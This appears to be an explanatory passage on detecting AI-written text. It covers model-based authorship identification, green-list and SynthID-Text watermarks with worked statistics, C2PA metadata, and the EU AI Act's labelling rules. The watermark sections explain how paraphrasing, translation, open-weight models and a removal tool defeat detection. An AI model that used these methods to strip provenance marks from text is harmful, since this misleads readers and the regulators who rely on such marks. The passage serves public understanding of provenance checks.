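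A language model can sometimes identify who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. With no search engine or list of candidates, it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in a year. This ability might help an investigator who suspects that a site has put one scholar's name on another's work, but it could equally help a government find a dissident who writes under a pseudonym. Having a model reword the text gives the dissident some protection, so an honest person can have a good reason to publish text that detectors will flag.

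### How a green-list watermark works

A detector relies on patterns that happen to occur in a model's text. A watermark is a pattern that the developer adds on purpose by slightly influencing which tokens the model picks. Readers can't see it, but someone with the developer's secret key can test for it.

In the version that is easiest to follow, the software uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before it picks each token. It raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would. The lists change at every step, and to a reader the text looks normal. The detector uses the key to recreate the lists and counts the green tokens. It then calculates:

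z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

- T is the number of tokens in the text.
- G is the number of those tokens that are green.
- γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list.
- z measures how far the count is above what chance would produce.

In text without the watermark, about γT tokens will be green by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the green count typically varies from γT. If the company flags texts with a z above 4, it will wrongly flag about 1 in 30,000 unmarked texts.

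Suppose the green list holds half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5) and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 65%. The first two rows of the table show a text of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and a post of 25 tokens. In the other rows, somebody has replaced half the tokens with words chosen without the key, which lowers the green share to 57.5%.

| Text | T | G on average | Expected by chance (γT) | Standard deviation | z |
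|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short article | 200 | 130 | 100 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Social media post | 25 | 16.25 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Short article, half replaced | 200 | 115 | 100 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| Long article, half replaced | 800 | 460 | 400 | 14.1 | 4.2 |

The post has the same proportion of green tokens as the short article, but its score could easily be due to chance. A watermark is therefore of little use against an operation that mainly publishes short comments, unless someone can collect many comments from one author and test them together.

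The last two rows show that whether paraphrasing removes a watermark depends partly on the length of the text. Paraphrasing hides the pattern in the short article but leaves enough of it to detect in an article four times as long. The table somewhat overstates how well the watermark survives, because replacing one token can also change the lists for the tokens that follow.

### SynthID-Text

Google has marked text from Gemini with a different method, SynthID-Text, since 2024, and Anthropic adopted a version of it in August 2026. The software draws several candidate tokens as usual and picks one through a small tournament, rather than raising the scores of certain tokens.

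Suppose Claude is describing the weather and draws "wet", "damp", "wet" and "rainy" as candidates for the next word. A likely word can be drawn more than once. The key and the preceding tokens give each word a random-looking number, here 0 for "wet" and 1 for the others. In the first round, "damp" beats one "wet" and "rainy" beats the other. The two winners get new numbers for the final, and if "rainy" has the higher one, Claude writes "rainy". The detector later recalculates the numbers for every word in the text. Winners tend to have high numbers, so a high average suggests that the text came from the model.

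The model might have picked any of the candidate words anyway, and Google can set up the tournament so that, across all the numbers the key might produce, each word wins as often as the model would have picked it without a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look as random as die rolls, but someone who knows the players used pi can check the record of the game afterwards.

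Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared answers with and without the watermark, and also compared unmarked answers that differed only in the random numbers used to pick tokens. For ordinary prose, the watermark changed quality no more than a new set of random numbers did.

The watermark was also rather hard to detect. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector flagged 39% of marked texts at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. At the longer length, about 300 words, roughly four in ten marked articles would have passed as unmarked even if nobody had tried to disguise them. The researchers used a simple detector based on averaging, and a trained one might do better. Google and Anthropic may also use stronger settings, but neither has published enough for outsiders to find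 out.

The watermark signal is weakest where a model has few words to choose from. If Claude is writing the full name of a town council, only one next word may be right, so the tournament can't affect the choice. A news report full of names, dates and figures should therefore carry a weaker watermark than a short story of the same length.

### What a watermark misses and whom it marks

Paraphrasing with another model greatly weakens either kind of watermark, because the other model picks its words without the key. Translating the text has a similar effect. According to Nemecek and colleagues, theorists have shown that someone who can repeatedly rewrite a text and judge the quality of each version can remove any watermark that doesn't degrade the text. Fear of watermarks has also created demand for tools to remove them. One tool, said to remove Claude's watermark, gained more than 10,000 stars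 on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

Open-weight models are a bigger gap. The software that picks the tokens also adds the watermark, so a person who runs the model on their own computer can use software that doesn't add one. Neither method would have marked CopyCop's articles unless the network had switched it on, which it had no reason to do.

Editing also causes problems for watermarking. If Tull writes the duck story himself and asks Claude to correct the grammar, nearly all the words remain his, and the watermark in the few corrections may be too faint to detect. If a charity writes an accurate leaflet and has Claude translate it, the whole leaflet carries the mark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude just to tidy up their own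 drafts could cause them to be marked as AI. Anthropic's later explanation suggests that this will seldom happen with light proofreading, but heavier editing could well leave a mark.

Not everyone can test for the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers. A newspaper editor might get access, but the birdwatcher in Marrowby probably would not. Each company also has its own key, so a fact-checker who finds no Claude watermark still doesn't know whether the content came from Gemini. Nemecek and colleagues report that no shared service checks for several companies' watermarks at once.

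Some users worry that a watermark could identify them. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no information about the user, and Anthropic writes that its mark can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. But a company could in principle give each customer a different key and check which one matches a text. Outsiders can't tell from the text alone whether a company does this, so dissidents who use these services have to trust the company until an independent auditor can inspect its keys.

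### Signed metadata

Pictures and other files can carry a record of where they came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers, photo-editing software and AI companies use it. When Claude creates a supported file, Anthropic attaches a short, cryptographically signed note that Claude made or processed it. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without Anthropic's signing key. If someone alters the signed material, the check fails.

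The record is much easier to remove than to forge. Taking a screenshot, changing the format or saving the file again can strip it out, and the picture looks the same without it. C2PA also does little for the text of an article. If Tull copies Claude's words from a document and pastes them into the *Courier*'s website, the signed record stays with the document.

Metadata could help expose the rest of a false front, such as when an invented reporter's portrait still carries a note from an image generator. It would not help with Kate Howell, because her photograph seems to have been genuine. A genuine signed photograph of the empty pond in Marrowby would not be evidence that the council had removed the ducks.

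### What European law requires

The European Union now requires much of this marking under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. AI systems already on the market by then were given extra time, which has now run out. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that they had until 2 December to start marking what they produce.

Article 50 gives separate duties to providers, which supply AI systems, and to deployers, which use them. The wording below follows Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that shows this year's amendments:

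| | Provider, such as OpenAI | Deployer, such as a publisher |
|---|---|---|
| What it must do | Mark text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their AI origin | Tell readers when AI has generated or manipulated text that informs the public "on matters of public interest" |
| Main exception for text | The system only assists with standard editing, or does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning | The text has undergone human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility" for it |

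Deployers must also disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or manipulated images, audio or video that people could mistake for something real.

The provider's marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Companies can therefore argue about how much reliability is feasible, particularly for short texts. The editing exception would probably cover correcting the grammar in Tull's draft, but it would be hard to apply to the LKM network's rewriting, because a new political slant changes an article's meaning.

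The exception for publishers who take editorial responsibility is broad. If a newspaper in the EU had printed Ervin B. Hoskins's column after its editor read and approved it, the paper would not have had to label it, even if ChatGPT had written every word. The rule is sensible for a newspaper that checks its articles and answers for its mistakes, but it applies even when the author is invented, as long as someone reviews the article and takes responsibility for it. Tull could try to use it too, by arguing that he reviews every article in the *Courier* himself.

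He might also claim that the Act doesn't apply to him. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes that it exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which could cover many people who post AI content on social media. Someone who posts a single false article might find it easier to claim this exemption than someone who runs a fake newspaper. The paper therefore argues that labelling by the platforms probably remains essential.

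Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, the final version of which the European Commission published on 10 June. The code generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking, such as a watermark and metadata. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its list does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but their systems must still follow the law if it applies to them.

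Media companies that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exception, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. An honest newspaper therefore doesn't need to create a separate review process for AI.

Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A large AI provider has good reason to take that risk seriously, but a Moscow operation that hides its owners has much less reason to, because a regulator would first have to identify them.

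California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, is narrower. It requires large providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text, so it would not have required a mark on any of Hoskins's columns.

*Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) points out that neither the EU's AI Act nor China's labelling rules requires companies to test whether detection works equally well in different languages. A mark that works in English may be weaker in other languages, and several operations in the threat reports wrote in languages such as Bengali, Spanish and Arabic.

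### A label shows how a text was made

The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) describes the purpose of Article 50 as helping people recognise AI content, which should reduce the risk of deception. This helps with a fake video of a politician, because viewers who learn that AI made the video also learn that it doesn't record a real event. Readers who learn that AI wrote a text find out much less about whether it is true, because people can write lies and a model can accurately summarise the minutes of a council meeting.

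The table shows what a perfectly accurate AI label would have told readers about four texts, the last of them invented:

| Text | Would the label apply? | What would still mislead readers |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop's story that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House | Probably not, since a person seems to have written it | The claim is false |
| The Burke Institute's copied article on migration | No | Somebody else wrote it |
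| Ervin B. Hoskins's column | Perhaps, depending on how much ChatGPT changed | Hoskins does not exist |
| A true flood warning that a council translated with Claude | Yes | Nothing |

Only the text that readers ought to trust would be certain to carry the label. Readers who learned to treat the label as a warning might ignore the flood, or believe the story about Highgrove House if it had no label. The Burke Institute had copied nearly all the articles that OpenAI checked, so searching for the original wording would have revealed far more about them than testing for AI.

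A watermark is more useful when it contradicts a publisher's claim. If the *Courier* says its reporters write every word and a fact-checker finds a strong watermark in 40 of its articles, the claim is false, and the fact-checker has good reason to ask who the reporters are. A watermark in a single article by a freelancer is much weaker grounds for suspicion, because she may have used Claude to translate her own work. An editor could learn more by calling her and asking how she got the story.
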